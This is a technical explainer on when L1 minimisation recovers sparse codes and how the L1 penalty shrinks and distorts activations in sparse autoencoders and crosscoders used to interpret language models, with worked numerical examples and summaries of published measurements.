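Minimising L1 recovers every code with at most k active latents if and only if every nonzero vector e that the decoder maps to zero has a smaller L1 norm on any k latents than on the remaining latents. Suppose this fails for some e and some set S of k latents. Let one code contain the entries of e in S, and let another contain the remaining entries with their signs reversed. Both codes decode to the same vector, and the second has an L1 norm no larger than the first, so L1 minimisation cannot single out the first.

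In the plane, every e is a multiple of (1, 1, 1). Any one entry is smaller in magnitude than the other two combined, so the property holds for k = 1. Any two entries combined are larger in magnitude than the third, so it fails for k = 2. Splitting e gives (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, −1) again.

The null space property is stricter than necessary for the codes of a sparse autoencoder, which are non-negative. If the solver forbids negative activations, the only alternatives to (1, 1, 0) are (1 + t, 1 + t, t) with t > 0. Their L1 norm is 2 + 3t, so minimising L1 does recover (1, 1, 0). The property is also hard to check, since it covers infinitely many vectors e and a huge number of sets S.

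### Proving that one code is the minimum

It is much easier to prove that one particular code h has the smallest L1 norm for its x. The proof is a list of d numbers, the dual certificate v, which satisfies two conditions:

- dᵢᵀv = 1 for every latent with a positive activation, and −1 for every latent with a negative one
- |dⱼᵀv| ≤ 1 for every inactive latent

Let g be any other code that produces x. No inner product dᵢᵀv exceeds 1 in absolute value, so ‖g‖₁ ≥ Σ gᵢdᵢᵀv = (Dg)ᵀv = xᵀv. Since h also produces x, the first condition gives xᵀv = Σ hᵢdᵢᵀv = ‖h‖₁. So ‖g‖₁ ≥ ‖h‖₁, and h minimises the L1 norm among codes that produce x. It is the only minimiser if the inner products for inactive latents are strictly between −1 and 1 and the active columns are linearly independent.

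For the code (2, 0, 0), the vector v = (1, 0) is a certificate, since its inner products with the three directions are 1, −½ and −½. For (1, 1, 0), the first condition forces v = (1, √3), whose inner product with d₃ is −2, so no certificate exists if codes can have negative entries. If codes must be non-negative, inactive latents need only satisfy dⱼᵀv ≤ 1, which −2 does.

Neither condition depends on the sizes of the activations. If minimising L1 recovers one code, it also recovers every other code with the same support and signs.

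### Restricted isometry and random dictionaries

Coherence compares columns two at a time, and its bound assumes that all the small overlaps add up in the worst possible way. The restricted isometry property, which Candès and Tao introduced, considers larger groups of columns together. Its constant δₛ is the smallest number for which

(1 − δₛ)‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δₛ)‖h‖²

for every code h with at most s active latents, where ‖·‖ is ordinary length. A small δₛ means that D nearly preserves the lengths of sparse codes. The difference between two codes with k active latents each can have 2k non-zero entries, so the relevant constant is δ₂ₖ. If it is below 1, two such codes never produce the same vector.

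*The restricted isometry property and its implications for compressed sensing* (Candès, 2008) proves that minimising L1 recovers every code with k active latents if δ₂ₖ < √2 − 1, or about 0.414. If h₀ also has many small activations, the L1 norm of the error is at most a constant times the sum of all but the k largest activations.

Cai and Zhang later raised this threshold to 1/√2, about 0.707, by proving that any δ₂ₖ below it is enough. The threshold cannot go higher, because Davies and Gribonval had already constructed examples, described in *New Bounds for Restricted Isometry Constants* (2009), where recovery can fail once δ₂ₖ reaches 1/√2. For unit-length columns, δ₂ equals the coherence, so the three directions in the plane have δ₂ = 0.5. They fail Candès's condition for k = 1 but satisfy Cai and Zhang's.

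Computing δ₂ₖ for a given dictionary means examining every group of 2k columns, which is impractical. Researchers instead prove that random dictionaries almost always have a small δ₂ₖ. *A Simple Proof of the Restricted Isometry Property for Random Matrices* (Baraniuk, Davenport and colleagues, 2008) combines two facts. First, the probability that a random dictionary distorts the length of any one fixed code by more than a given fraction shrinks exponentially in d. Second, to bound the distortion of every code on one support, it is enough to bound it on a finite grid of codes whose size grows exponentially in k. There are at most (eN/k)ᵏ supports of size k, so the total chance of failure is small if d is at least some constant times k ln(N/k).

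The constant makes a practical difference to how many dimensions are needed. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) sets it to 1 and estimates that nonlinear recovery of a million features, with 100 active at a time, needs about 920 dimensions. For random dictionaries with N much larger than d, Bruckstein and colleagues give a more precise formula, d ≈ 2k ln(N/d), which yields about 1,300. A language model with 4,096 dimensions would have enough by either estimate.

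### The typical case

Coherence theorems give guarantees that hold even for the worst possible code, but most codes are much easier to recover. Bruckstein and colleagues tested this with a random dictionary of 200 columns in 100 dimensions. Its coherence was 0.424, so the theorem guaranteed recovery only for codes with one active latent. In 100 trials at each level of sparsity, L1 minimisation recovered the true code with up to 26 active latents. A greedy method did slightly better, but its advantage disappears when all the activations have the same magnitude.

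The success rate fell quickly as the number of active latents increased. For random Gaussian dictionaries, this drop becomes a phase transition as d increases with d/N and k/d fixed. The probability that minimising L1 finds the sparsest code tends to 1 when k/d is below a critical value that depends on d/N, and to 0 when k/d is above it.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues tested recovery on synthetic data that imitates superposition. They gave the true dictionary to FISTA, an algorithm that solves the L1 problem separately for each vector. It recovered the codes almost perfectly at every scale they tried, even for combinations of features missing from the data used to train other methods.

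### Noise and the wrong support

A dictionary is unlikely to explain a real activation vector exactly. If x = Dh₀ + z, where the noise z has length at most η, the solver can look for the smallest L1 norm among codes that reconstruct x to within η. For a suitable λ, this gives the same code as the lasso. According to Bruckstein and colleagues, if k < ¼(1 + 1/μ), the solution h satisfies

‖h − h₀‖² ≤ 4η² / (1 − μ(4k − 1))

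For μ = 0.038 and k = 5, the error is at most about 3.8η. Candès gives a similar bound based on restricted isometry. At δ₂ₖ = 0.2, the error is at most 8.5η plus 4.2/√k times the sum of the activations outside the k largest.

A code can be close to h₀ and still have dozens of small false activations. That is a serious problem for interpretability, where people want to know which features are present. The lasso needs a further condition to find the right support, which Zhao and Yu named the irrepresentable condition in 2006. Let D_S contain the active columns and s the signs of their activations. The condition is

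|dⱼᵀD_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s| < 1 for every inactive latent j

The condition follows from shrinkage, which leaves part of the signal in the reconstruction error. If there is no noise and the right latents are on, that remainder is λD_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s. An inactive latent switches on if its column's inner product with the remainder exceeds λ, so the condition fails when that column overlaps too much with the active ones taken together. For example, an overlap of 0.6 with each of two orthogonal active columns is too much, because the inner product is then 1.2λ.

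The vector D_S(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹s is also the shortest vector that meets the first requirement for a dual certificate. If it fails the second requirement, a longer vector may still meet both. Minimising L1 with exact reconstruction can therefore find the right support even when the lasso adds false activations for every small positive λ, although these activations shrink as λ decreases.

The irrepresentable condition depends on the signs of the activations. Tropp's *Greed is Good* gives a stronger condition that works for any signs. Each inactive column has a best approximation as a combination of the active columns. If the absolute weights in every such combination add up to less than 1, both L1 minimisation and the greedy method recover the code.

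With noise, the true activations must also be large enough that the penalty doesn't set them to zero. When they are, the lasso has its own phase transition for random dictionaries. Wainwright showed in 2009 that the lasso needs d to be about 2k ln(N − k) + k + 1 to find the exact support.

### A layer of 512 neurons

Take a layer with d = 512 and a dictionary with N = 2,048 columns. The Welch bound gives the lowest coherence that any dictionary of this size could have:

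μ ≥ √((N − d) / (d(N − 1))) = √(1,536 / (512 × 2,047)) ≈ 0.038

The coherence theorem then requires k < ½(1 + 26.1), or about 13.6, so it covers at most 13 active features. For a random dictionary, the largest inner product among its 2.1 million pairs of columns is about 0.22, which reduces the limit to 2.

The typical case is much better. A common rule of thumb, d ≈ 2k ln(N/k), allows about 78 active features, but it gives a low figure at this size because it approximates the case where k is a tiny fraction of N. The formula from Bruckstein and colleagues gives 185, but it assumes that N is much larger than d, and here N is only four times d. The phase transition computed numerically for d/N = ¼ is at about 137 active features, or 187 if the solver requires activations to be non-negative.

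| What the result promises | Dictionary | Largest k |
|---|---|---|
| L1 recovers every code, by coherence | Random | 2 |
| L1 recovers every code, by coherence | Lowest possible coherence | 13 |
| The lasso finds the support of a typical code | Random | 31 |
| L1 recovers every code, by phase transition | Random | 33 |
| L1 recovers a typical code, by rule of thumb | Random | 78 |
| L1 recovers a typical code, by phase transition | Random | 137 |
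| The same, for non-negative codes | Random | 187 |
| The sparsest code is unique | Random | 256 |

The phase transition figures are limits for large problems, so at this size success would fade gradually around them.

Researchers who trained autoencoders of this size on Pythia-70M, a small language model, measured an L0 of between 13 and 81. The coherence theorem just covers 13 active features, but only if the dictionary has the lowest possible coherence. The upper figure of 81 is slightly above the rule of thumb and well below the computed transition at 137. For most of this range, L1 could therefore recover typical codes from a random dictionary, although no coherence theorem would apply. For a coherence theorem to cover 81 active features, the layer would need about 19,400 dimensions, if the dictionary still had four times as many columns as dimensions.

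The lasso's limit of 31 is the most relevant comparison, because a sparse autoencoder's loss has the lasso's form and people interpret the support. This limit is in the lower part of the measured range. The measured counts describe what the autoencoders output, and the number of features active in Pythia-70M itself could be higher or lower.

### Could a language model's dictionary qualify?

Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *From superposition to sparse codes*, rely on compressed sensing for one of their three steps in extracting interpretable features from neural networks. They state that recovery needs extra assumptions, such as sparsity. But sparsity is not enough if the dictionary's columns are too similar, and some similar columns can be useful in a language model. Vompa (2026), in *High-Probability Guarantees for Linear Accessibility in Feature Superposition*, gives the example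 of "Christmas" and "December". These features often occur together, so similar directions can reinforce each other and make both easier to read.

One such pair rules out most guarantees. If two columns have an inner product of 0.8, the coherence theorem covers only k = 1. The restricted isometry constant δ₂ₖ is then at least 0.8 for every k, above the 1/√2 limit, so the restricted isometry theorems don't apply. L1 could still recover most codes, because the pair makes little difference when neither feature is active.

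The irrepresentable condition can fail when "Christmas" is active and "December" is not, as in "Christmas in July". Suppose 30 unrelated features are also active and the directions are otherwise random in 512 dimensions. The overlap with "Christmas" alone brings the left side of the condition to 0.8 for "December", so the condition fails if the other features add 0.2. This happens about 9% of the time. An inactive feature unrelated to any of the active ones has about a 0.004% chance of a false activation of the same sign. When both "Christmas" and "December" are active, their strengths are harder to separate because the noise in the difference between them grows by a factor of about 2.2.

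Chaudhry, Yano and Monod go further in *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), claiming that overcomplete dictionaries for language models necessarily violate the irrepresentable condition. This is too strong without a condition on k, the number of active latents. Any dictionary without parallel columns satisfies the irrepresentable condition when one latent is active, and a random dictionary of this size satisfies it for most supports of up to about 30 latents. Their claim is more plausible for dictionaries with many groups of similar columns.

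The results for typical codes assume that the directions are random and unrelated to which features are active together. In a language model, both the directions and the combinations of active features depend on the training text, so the figure of 137 may be far too high or, for some kinds of structure, too low.

Opposite directions are less of a problem than similar ones. Elhage and colleagues trained toy networks that sometimes stored features in pairs with an inner product of −1. A dictionary containing such a pair has a coherence of 1 and a spark of 2, so the theorems for signed codes give no guarantee. But if activations cannot be negative and the two features are never active together, the sign of the vector along their shared line shows which one is present.

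Nobody can yet check these conditions for a real language model, because they concern the directions the model itself uses. Researchers can measure the coherence of an autoencoder's learned dictionary, but its columns may differ from those directions.

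## How L1 shrinks the features that are active

Minimising ½‖x − Dh‖² + λ‖h‖₁ can identify exactly which latents are active and still give them the wrong strengths. This happens even with a perfect dictionary, no noise and an exact solver, because the penalty falls whenever an active latent becomes a little weaker.

### One feature

Suppose one feature is present at strength g, so that x is g times a column of D. If its latent has activation h, the loss is

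½(g − h)² + λh, with h ≥ 0

The slope of this loss is h − g + λ, which is zero at h = g − λ. If g is less than λ, the slope is positive for every h above zero, so the minimum is at h = 0. The solution is therefore

h = max(g − λ, 0)

Statisticians call this soft thresholding. It removes every feature weaker than λ and subtracts λ from the rest.

We can instead replace the L1 term with a fixed penalty c for each active latent. Leaving the latent off gives a loss of ½g². Turning it on adds c to the loss at any strength, so the best activation is g, which leaves no error. The latent should therefore be on if ½g² > c, or equivalently if g > √(2c). This rule is called hard thresholding, and with c = 0.125 it has the same cut-off as the L1 penalty with λ = 0.5.

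| True strength | L1 activation | Share lost | L1 penalty | L0 activation | L0 price |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 10% | 2.25 | 5 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% | 0.25 | 1 | 0.125 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 100% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The L1 penalty has the same slope at every strength, so it shrinks both features by 0.5. The strong feature falls from 5 to 4.5, losing a tenth of its strength, and the weaker one falls from 1 to 0.5, losing half. L1 therefore distorts the weaker feature more in proportion to its strength, even though the strong feature's penalty is nine times as large. The ratio between the two rises from 5 to 9.

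If the columns of D are orthogonal, the loss splits into a separate problem of this kind for each latent, where g is the inner product of x with the latent's column. A ReLU encoder can compute the L1 solution exactly, using the column as its weights and −λ as its bias. It cannot compute hard thresholding, because a ReLU's output rises continuously from zero. Doubling the encoder's weights and bias would correct the output for the feature of strength 1 but raise the output for the feature of strength 5 to 9.

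### Features that overlap

When columns overlap, the features no longer all lose the same amount. Let D_S contain the active columns. The optimality conditions that Chaudhry and colleagues use imply, for a plain L1 penalty, that every active column has an inner product of exactly λ with the reconstruction error. Solving for the activations gives

h_S = (D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹D_Sᵀx − λ(D_SᵀD_S)⁻¹**1**

where **1** is a list of ones. The first term is the ordinary least-squares fit using the same latents, which equals the true strengths if the support is right and there is no noise. The second term is the shrinkage.

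When two active features have columns with inner product ρ, the formula gives a shrinkage of λ/(1 + ρ) for each activation. With λ = 0.5, two features with ρ = 0.5 each shrink by 0.33. The first two directions in the plane have ρ = −0.5, so their activations each shrink by 1. The shrinkage is larger because the two features partly cancel each other, so reducing both adds little reconstruction error.

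With three or more features, the penalty can make one of them stronger. If two columns are orthogonal, a third has an inner product of 0.6 with both, and all three features have a true strength of 2, then with λ = 0.5 the first two activations fall to 1.29 and the third rises to 2.36. The third feature can partly replace both of the others at once, so using more of it lowers the sum of the activations. This sum always falls when the support stays the same, here from 6 to 4.93.

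### Why a smaller penalty does not solve the problem

A smaller λ causes less shrinkage but removes less noise. Suppose the inner product of each column with the noise in x has mean zero and standard deviation σ. Among N columns, the largest of these inner products is about σ√(2 ln N), or 4.1σ for a dictionary of 4,096 latents. Keeping all the inactive latents off therefore requires a λ of about 4.1σ, and soft thresholding subtracts that amount from every real feature. If the support were known and the active columns were orthogonal, a least-squares fit would typically be wrong by only about σ. Halving λ would halve the bias, but about 85 columns would have inner products with the noise that exceed the new λ.

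Statisticians met this dilemma in the lasso. *Sure Independence Screening for Ultra-High Dimensional Feature Space* credits Fan and Li with pointing out the bias in 2001 and Zou with proving it in 2006. In *Variable Selection via Nonconcave Penalized Likelihood and its Oracle Properties*, Fan and Li wanted a penalty that sets small coefficients to zero, leaves large ones nearly unbiased and doesn't make the estimate jump when the data change slightly. L1 fails the second requirement and hard thresholding fails the third. With hard thresholding, an activation jumps from 0 to about 0.5 as g passes the cut-off.

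No other convex penalty with the same cut-off would shrink active features less than L1 does. For one feature with strength g before the penalty p(h) is applied, the minimum is at h = g − p′(h), where p′ is the slope of the penalty. To remove features of strength up to λ, the slope must be λ at zero. To leave strong features unchanged, the slope must fall to zero as h grows, but the slope of a convex function never falls. Every convex penalty with this cut-off therefore subtracts at least λ from each feature that survives, and L1 subtracts exactly λ. The shrinkage results from convexity, which was the reason for replacing the count with L1.

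The lasso generally lacks the oracle property, and *A Selective Overview of Variable Selection in High Dimensional Feature Space* (2009) traces this failure to the lasso's bias. A method has the oracle property if, with enough data, it finds the right support and estimates the coefficients as precisely as if the support were known in advance. Zou's adaptive lasso gains the property by penalising coefficients less if a first estimate suggests they are large. However, Pötscher and Schneider (2008), in *On the Distribution of the Adaptive LASSO Estimator*, question the property's practical relevance, because the guarantee of finding the right support comes with a slower worst-case rate of convergence.

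Another remedy uses L1 only to choose which latents are active, then refits their strengths with little or no penalty. If the columns are orthogonal, refitting with no penalty adds λ back to every active latent, which turns soft thresholding into hard thresholding. The features of strength 5 and 1 return to their true values, but the feature of strength 0.3 stays at zero.

### Shrinkage in a small language model

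*Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues) credits Wright and Sharkey with drawing attention to shrinkage in sparse autoencoders. In early 2024, Wright and Sharkey trained the Pythia-70M autoencoders mentioned earlier, one on the output of each of the model's six layers. Their penalty coefficient of 0.002 corresponds to λ = 0.512, so soft thresholding predicts that each active feature will lose about half a unit.

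On average, a reconstruction was between 0.84 and 0.89 times as long as its activation vector in the first five layers and 0.995 times as long in the last layer.

A ratio of output length to input length below 1 doesn't prove shrinkage. Rajamanoharan and colleagues show that an autoencoder with no bias in its scale still produces outputs that are shorter than its inputs on average if it misses part of the input, because its average squared output length equals the average squared input length minus the average squared error. Even with no shrinkage, an autoencoder that misses 20% of the squared length produces outputs about 0.89 times as long as its inputs.

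Wright and Sharkey's next experiment helps separate the two effects. They gave each latent an adjustable scale factor, froze the encoder and continued training the decoder without the L1 penalty. Freezing the encoder kept the same latents active on the same tokens. When they also trained the encoder, many more latents became active.

Refitting the decoders raised the length ratio in the first five layers to between 0.92 and 0.98. The original outputs were therefore about 7% to 9% shorter than those of a decoder trained without the penalty. The remaining gap below 1 has other causes, such as features the autoencoder missed.

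Refitting reduced the squared error by an average of 8.76% and recovered 24.11% of the perplexity gap. Perplexity measures how badly a language model predicts text, and the gap is how much perplexity rises when the autoencoder's reconstructions replace a layer's own output. Changing only the scale factors, with the decoder's directions fixed, reduced the error by 6% and recovered about 16% of the gap.

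A scale factor cannot fully undo soft thresholding. If a feature sometimes has strength 5 and sometimes 1, its activations with λ = 0.5 are 4.5 and 0.5. The first needs multiplying by 1.11 and the second by 2, so no single factor corrects both. The original errors in strength may therefore have been large even if rescaling helps only modestly.

### An unexpected effect of frequency

Wright and Sharkey derived their prediction from a model with a single feature that is either absent or present at a fixed strength. The feature's frequency multiplies the whole loss, so it doesn't change where the minimum is. If features interfere little with one another, L1 should shrink each one's activation by the same amount, however rare the feature is.

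They tested this on layer 5, leaving out latents that were almost never active. As predicted, weaker latents needed larger scale factors (the correlation between the factor and the logarithm of strength was −0.71). The absolute increase in activation had almost no correlation with strength (−0.08), which also fits a constant loss of activation. But frequently active latents needed larger factors than rare ones (correlation 0.79) and had larger absolute increases in activation (correlation 0.57). The simple model predicted no relationship with frequency.

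Wright and Sharkey suggested that frequency might matter through regression dilution, the tendency of noise in a predictor to lower its fitted coefficient. When a feature is rare, a larger share of its latent's activations may be spurious, caused by other features with similar directions. The latent is then a noisy predictor, and training lowers its activation. They thought refitting the decoder couldn't correct this because the noise arises in the encoder, so they still expected scale factors not to depend on frequency.

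Accidental activations, in which a latent is on but its feature is absent, could lower the scale factor found by the refit. Suppose a latent has activation 0.5 whenever it is on, and its feature's true strength is 1. If the feature is always present when the latent is on, the best scale factor is 2. If the feature is present only half of those times, the best factor is 1, because doubling the activation would also double the accidental activations. This would explain why rare latents received smaller factors, but Wright and Sharkey did not test it.

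### Applying L1 only to the choice of latents

An activation in a standard autoencoder shows both whether a feature is present and how strong it is. Rajamanoharan and colleagues separated these two tasks in their Gated Sparse Autoencoder and applied L1 only to the first. The autoencoder computes a gate value and a magnitude for each latent. If the gate value is positive, the latent turns on and the magnitude sets its activation.

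The L1 penalty applies to the positive gate values. The on/off decision has no usable gradient, so the loss includes a second reconstruction that uses these gate values as activations and trains useful gates to open. This reconstruction passes through a frozen copy of the decoder, so the penalised gate values cannot directly influence the dictionary. The magnitudes and the real decoder learn from the main reconstruction error, which does not penalise activation strength.

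The gate and the magnitude use the same encoder direction for each latent and differ only in scale and bias. The encoder is therefore equivalent to a ReLU that stays at zero up to a threshold and then jumps, so it can perform hard thresholding.

Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured shrinkage with γ, the average squared length of the reconstructions divided by their average inner product with the inputs. Dividing every reconstruction by γ reduces the squared error as far as uniform rescaling can, so γ = 1 when an autoencoder has no overall bias in scale, even if it misses part of its input.

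On layer 20 of Google's Gemma-7B language model, standard autoencoders that used most of their latents had γ between 0.77 and 0.88. Their reconstructions needed lengthening by 29% with about 10 active latents per token, and by 14% with a smaller penalty and 46 active latents. Gated autoencoders on the same layer had γ within 2% of 1 when they used most of their latents. Shrinkage was milder on layer 4 of Pythia-2.8B, where standard autoencoders had γ between 0.97 and 0.98.

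At many of the locations tested in the language models, Gated autoencoders needed about half as many active latents as standard ones to preserve the model's predictions equally well. The standard autoencoders had 50% more latents in total, to make up for the extra computation that Gated training needs.

Correcting the shrinkage accounts for only a small part of this improvement. On a one-layer language model, Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions and the choice of active latents in a trained standard autoencoder, then learned a new scale and shift for each activation. This removed the overall shrinkage but left most of the gap to the Gated design. The rest must come from better choices of active latents or better directions.

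Letting the second reconstruction update the decoder lowered performance, which suggests that the pressure from L1 also harms the dictionary. But when a greedy search for each input replaced the encoders, the best Gated dictionary was only marginally better than the best standard one. Much of the Gated autoencoder's advantage therefore seems to lie in how its encoder detects features.

The effect on interpretability was less clear. Raters scored each latent 0, 1 or 2 for whether they could explain it, mostly without knowing which design it came from. Gated latents scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26, and a separate test didn't find a significant advantage. A latent can respond to a recognisable concept even if its activations are too low.

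### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, directly measured the error in activation strength in a small synthetic network. For each of 5,000 activation vectors, he held the set of active latents fixed and adjusted their activations to minimise the reconstruction error. For an L1 autoencoder with about four active latents per vector, the latents' activations rose by an average of 22.5%, and the squared error fell by 91.2%.

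Bal ran the same test on a TopK autoencoder, which keeps a fixed number of the largest activations and has no L1 penalty. The adjustment changed its activations by only −0.05% on average, so they had no systematic bias. Its squared error still fell by 64.8%, because individual activations had been too high or too low. The 91.2% reduction for L1 therefore cannot all come from correcting shrinkage. That reduction is far larger than the 8.76% Wright and Sharkey found, partly because Bal adjusted every activation separately for every input, whereas Wright and Sharkey learned one decoder for all inputs.

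In 2026, Chaudhry and colleagues measured shrinkage on layer 3 of Pythia-70M by summing the absolute entries of the inputs and of their reconstructions. For a plain L1 autoencoder with around 22 active latents, the reconstructions' sum was up to about 25% lower. The sum also falls when an autoencoder fails to reconstruct part of its input. A TopK autoencoder with 128 active latents lost almost 5% without any L1 penalty, so missing information probably causes part of the 25% loss.

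Shrinkage may also affect which features an autoencoder learns. *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training* (2025) found that ReLU and TopK autoencoders responded differently to brief extra training aimed at preserving the language model's predictions. It suggests shrinkage and generally worse reconstructions as possible reasons why the ReLU autoencoders have more room to improve, but doesn't separate the two.

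When researchers compare two models, shrinkage can make a shared concept look as if it belongs to only one of them. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) studies crosscoders, which are sparse autoencoders trained on two language models at once. Each latent has one activation and a separate decoder column for each model. If the column for the original model is close to zero, researchers may conclude that later training introduced the concept.

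The crosscoder's L1 penalty multiplies each feature's activation by the sum of the lengths of its two decoder columns, one for each model, so it can shrink one column to zero. Suppose a concept has strength 5 in a chat model and 0.4 in the base model from which the chat model was trained. With λ = 0.5, soft thresholding gives 4.5 and 0, so the concept appears to be new in the chat model even though the base model already had it weakly.

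Minder and colleagues trained an L1 crosscoder on the original and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and found 3,176 latents that looked specific to the chat model. They then checked whether those latents could help explain the original model's activations, including the part the crosscoder had failed to reconstruct. Most of the latents did not meet their criteria for being chat-specific. A crosscoder that limited the average number of active latents instead of using an L1 penalty largely avoided this problem.

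Shrinkage was only one cause. In other cases the crosscoder already represented the concept in the original model, but with a different combination of latents. The L1 penalty can be the same for one shared latent as for two separate ones, so it does not favor the shared latent.

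## When L1 and L0 choose different features

An L1 penalty can change which latents are active as well as how strongly they activate. Depending on the dictionary, L1 can favour many weak activations over a few strong ones or the opposite, though people often cite only the first preference to explain the change.

### Many weak activations or a few strong ones

Suppose a dictionary contains the same column twice, and x is 2 times that column. The codes (2, 0) and (1, 1) both reconstruct x and have an L1 norm of 2, but (2, 0) has an L0 of 1 and (1, 1) has an L0 of 2. The L1 penalty therefore neither discourages nor encourages splitting a feature between duplicate latents.

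When the columns differ, their directions matter. Take any non-negative code that reconstructs x exactly, so that x = Σ hᵢdᵢ. The inner product of both sides with the unit vector along x is ‖x‖ = Σ hᵢ cos θᵢ, where θᵢ is the angle between column dᵢ and x. Rearranging gives

‖h‖₁ = ‖x‖ / (average of cos θᵢ, weighted by activation)

This formula doesn't include the number of active latents, so among codes that reconstruct x exactly, the L1 norm is smallest for the one whose active latents are most closely aligned with x on average.

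Three weak activations can therefore beat two strong ones. Let x = (1, 1, 1), and let the dictionary contain the three axes and two more unit columns:

d₄ ≈ (0.88, −0.42, 0.23), d₅ ≈ (−0.42, 0.88, 0.23)

These two lie in a plane with x, on opposite sides of it. Each has a cosine of 0.4 with x, compared with 0.58 for each axis.

| Active latents | Activation of each | L0 | L1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The three axes | 1 | 3 | 3 |
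| d₄ and d₅ | 2.17 | 2 | 4.33 |

Minimising L0 selects d₄ and d₅, because no single column and no other pair can produce x. Minimising L1 instead selects the three axes, with dual certificate v = (1, 1, 1), whose inner product is 1 with each axis and only 0.69 with each of d₄ and d₅. L1 still selects the axes when some reconstruction error is allowed. For any λ below 1, the penalty shrinks the three axis activations to 1 − λ and leaves the other two latents off.

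Now add a sixth column that points along x. Its latent can reconstruct x alone with an activation of 1.73, which is lower than the L1 norm of either code in the table. No exact code can do better, because a cosine cannot exceed 1. The triangle inequality gives the same bound for codes with negative entries:

‖x‖ = ‖Σ hᵢdᵢ‖ ≤ Σ |hᵢ| = ‖h‖₁

With this dictionary, L1 favours one strong activation over three weak ones, and so does L0.

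### Why both penalties reward merging

Training can create a column like the sixth one. Suppose two orthogonal features often appear together, each at strength 1. Separate latents give an L1 norm of 2, while a merged latent that points along their sum gives √2, or about 1.41. The merger also lowers L0 from 2 to 1, so a latent that combines two features is not in itself evidence against L1.

Replacing two active latents with one merged latent always lowers L0 by 1, but the fall in L1 depends on the features' strengths and directions. For two features of strength 1 with a cosine of 0.5, L1 falls by only 0.27. For orthogonal features with strengths 5 and 0.4, it falls by 0.38.

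A merged latent can also lower L1 without lowering L0. It fixes the ratio between its features, so if their strengths vary independently, a second latent usually has to correct the ratio. For strengths of 1 and 0.5, the merged latent at 0.71 and one separate latent at 0.5 reconstruct the vector exactly. Their L1 norm is 1.21, compared with 1.5 for two separate latents, but L0 is 2 either way.

With enough latents, an autoencoder could give every input direction its own dictionary column. Each code would then have an L0 of 1 and the lowest possible L1, but the dictionary would not capture the features that different inputs share. In practice, this doesn't happen because the number of latents is limited and it is difficult to make each one respond to a single direction.

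### Weak false activations

The common claim is more accurate about weak activations that correspond to no real feature. An L1 penalty sets no minimum size for nonzero activations, whereas an L0 penalty of c per active latent rules out any below the hard-thresholding cut-off of √(2c). This holds even when columns overlap, because switching off a weaker latent would lower the penalty by more than it raises the reconstruction error.

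Shrinkage helps create these activations because it leaves part of every true feature in the reconstruction error. When many features are active, these leftover parts add up, and some inactive columns happen to overlap with the total by more than λ, which turns their latents on.

*False Discoveries Occur Early on the Lasso Path* (Su, Bogdan and Candès, 2015) shows that the lasso can select false columns before it finds all the true ones, even when the true features are strong and the columns are independent. In one simulation, 200 of 1,000 random columns in 1,010 dimensions were active. With columns scaled to length 1, each true activation was about 127 times the standard deviation of the noise. Ranking the columns by a least-squares fit put all 200 true ones first. As λ decreased, the lasso had selected 9 false columns by the time it found half of the true ones. When it had found all 200,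 19% of its selections were false. Over 100 repetitions, it selected an average of only 32 true columns before the first false one.

This dictionary has fewer columns than dimensions, so a vector without noise would have only one exact code, and the mistakes therefore don't come from several codes fitting equally well. Su and colleagues prove that, when the number of active columns is a fixed fraction of all columns in a large problem, no choice of λ keeps both the missed features and the false ones below certain levels, even without noise. If the true activations are all equal and there are fewer than d of them, a suitable L0 penalty finds them all, and the share of false ones approaches zero as the activations grow stronger, but nobody knows how to compute that solution efficiently.

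Their explanation also gives a rough estimate of the number of false activations in the earlier layer of 512 neurons with 2,048 random columns. When k true latents are on, the inner product of an inactive column with the residual has a standard deviation of about λ√(k/(512 − k)). At k = 30 this is 0.25λ, so probably none of the inactive columns exceeds λ. At k = 78 it is 0.42λ, and about 18 do. Lowering λ makes these false activations weaker but doesn't reduce their number.

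The problem is milder in sparser cases. With 18 active columns out of 1,000 in 250 dimensions and no noise, the lasso perfectly separated the true columns from the false ones in 75% of runs. With noise, and true activations at 9.3 times its level, an average of 13.4% of the lasso's selections were false by the time it had found all 18 true columns.

Trained autoencoders also have many weak activations with no clear meaning. *Improving SAE's by Sqrt()-ing L1 & Removing Lowest Activating Features*, a post on an L1 autoencoder for Pythia-70M, reports that when about 20 latents are active on a token, the strongest 5 or so make sense and the others make progressively less sense. Setting every activation below a fixed threshold to zero halved L0 and raised the language model's prediction loss by about 0.08. The reconstruction error also rose, so the weak activations carried some information.

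The same post describes replacing each activation in the penalty with its square root, which penalises activations below 1 more heavily and those above 1 less. The median activation rose from 0.28 to 0.43, and the model's predictions were better for the same L0 across most sparsity levels. But the new penalty also reduced shrinkage, so the improvement may not come from fewer weak activations.

### Composed features in toy models

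In *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (early 2024), Till argued that the L1 penalty could lead autoencoders to learn common combinations of features instead of the features themselves. He imagined three features and three latents. Features 1 and 2 are common and often appear together, while feature 3 is rare. The autoencoder could use one latent for feature 1 alone, one for feature 2 alone and one for both together, leaving none for feature 3. A ReLU encoder can do this with negative weights that keep the single-feature latents off when both features are present.

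Till's argument is based on the number of active latents, so it also applies to L0, but the size of the incentive differs. Suppose all three features are orthogonal and have strength 1, and feature 3 always appears alone. With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.1, combining features 1 and 2 lowers the loss if they appear together more than about 8 times as often as feature 3 appears. With an L0 penalty that has the same cut-off for a lone feature (c = 0.005), they must appear together more than about 99 times as often. The incentive is larger under L1 here because L1 penalises strong activations much more than this L0 penalty does.

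Anders and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested the idea on a network with two hidden dimensions. Each input contained one of two x features and one of two y features. The network stored the x features in opposite directions along one axis and the y features likewise along the other. The researchers trained L1 autoencoders on the hidden activations. When the x and y features always had equal strengths, the autoencoders mostly learned directions between the axes, and only one of five runs found any of the original features.

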